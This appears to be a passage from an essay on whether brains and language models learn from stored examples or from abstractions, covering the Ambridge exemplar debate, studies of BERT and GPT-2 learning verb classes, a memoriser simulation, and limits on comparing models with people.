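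*Abstractions are good for brains and machines* (Schuler, Kodner and Caplan, 2020) draws on a 2003 experiment in which David Freedman and colleagues recorded from the brains of monkeys trained to sort pictures that changed by small steps from cats to dogs. Many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex responded to specific pictures. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded similarly to animals on the same side of the cat–dog boundary, even when they looked very different, and very differently to animals on opposite sides, even when they looked similar. Part of the brain therefore responded to a continuous range of pictures with a sharp division.

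The recordings show that monkey brains represent categories as well as particular cases. The monkeys had learned these categories through training, so the result doesn't show how children learn grammar. Schuler and colleagues also doubt that people store everything they hear, since attention selects only part of it. Nor do they think a brain could compare every new sentence with all its memories in time to reply. They add that deep neural networks succeed by compressing their input into abstract classes instead of keeping detailed copies of individual items. That was a reasonable summary in 2020, but later extractions of whole novels show that a network can both compress its input and keep such copies.

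Another reply, *What does a radical exemplar view not predict?*, points out that people find some categories much easier to learn than others, even with the same number of examples, and that a theory based only on stored examples has to explain this difference. It also asks exemplar theorists to state which findings would count against their view, because otherwise anyone could explain a surprising result by choosing a different measure of similarity.

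In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, his response to the commentaries, Ambridge (2020) changed his mind and agreed that the choice between examples and abstractions was "something of a false dichotomy". He proposed that people store the examples they hear, subject to limits such as attention and forgetting, and represent them again at several levels of abstraction. He cited language models, including BERT and GPT-3, as simulations of this process. He still regarded traditional categories such as "subject, verb, object" as only rough descriptions of what people and networks learn.

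### Tests on language models

Researchers have since used language models to study how abstractions relate to examples. In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) tested how BERT, a model that fills in missing words, uses a new word after being exposed to it in only one sentence. BERT could extend the word's use according to its category, such as noun or verb, and they took this as evidence that abstractions can arise from storing examples.

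Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied whether a small version of GPT-2 learned about classes of verbs before it learned about individual verbs. They compared its predictions for the word after "to the" in sentences with 35 verbs like "give" and "sell", which call for a recipient, and 36 like "go" and "walk", which call for a place. The predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs in the same class began to differ from one another. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. In a simple system that only counted words, differences between individual verbs appeared first. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learned abstractions before details about particular verbs.

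Houghton and Kapatsinski showed that a system with no abstractions can produce the same order. Their simulated learner keeps a separate record for each verb and never uses information about one verb for another. It calculates

probability of a word = (times seen after the verb + k) ÷ (all observations of the verb + k × vocabulary size).

The larger k is, the less a single observation raises a word's probability. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, seeing "airport" once after a verb gives that word a probability of 50 per cent if k is 0.001, but only 0.2 per cent if k is 1. The table shows which difference appeared first in the simulations. The runs not counted there were ties or showed no clear result.

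| k | Difference between classes first | Difference between individual verbs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

This is partly due to how the researchers measured the two differences. A learner passes the test for classes if verbs from different classes are further apart than verbs from the same class, however small the distances. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the distances exceed a fixed threshold. A cautious learner keeps all the distances small for a long time, so it tends to pass the test for classes first.

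Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that GPT-2 is a pure memoriser, and their simulations don't show that it is. Their learner would fail completely on a verb it had never seen, because it doesn't apply what it learns about one verb to any other. BERT's success with a new word shows why the extent of a model's generalisation is more informative here than the order of learning.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the distinction between examples and abstractions makes sense for neural networks. Knowing which words follow "give" includes knowing what it has in common with "sell", so the network may have no separate place for the class both verbs belong to. They trace this idea to a 1986 network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, which learned regular and irregular past tenses in one set of connections. If they are right, nobody can divide a network's contents into stored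 examples and rules. The four tests don't require this division, since one can measure what a system stores in total and how it performs on new cases without it.

### Where the comparison with people fails

People can rely on stored examples and still generalise. If they reconstruct what they recall and use examples to deal with new cases, finding that a language model does the same is no reason to say that it only recalls.

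The same answer can be weaker evidence of generalisation in a model than in a person. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.4 billion words in 20 years. Llama 3.1's training corpus is roughly 8,000 times larger than that. A problem that is new to nearly every person may therefore have a close match in a model's training data. Models can also recite on a scale that is rare in people. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce a whole novel after ordinary training, whereas a person would probably need years of deliberate practice.

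Similar behaviour also doesn't establish a similar process, and on Block's view the process is part of what makes behaviour intelligent. The comparison can also become circular. Ambridge cited language models to show how people might build abstractions from examples, so citing his account of people to show that language models work this way adds no evidence about either.
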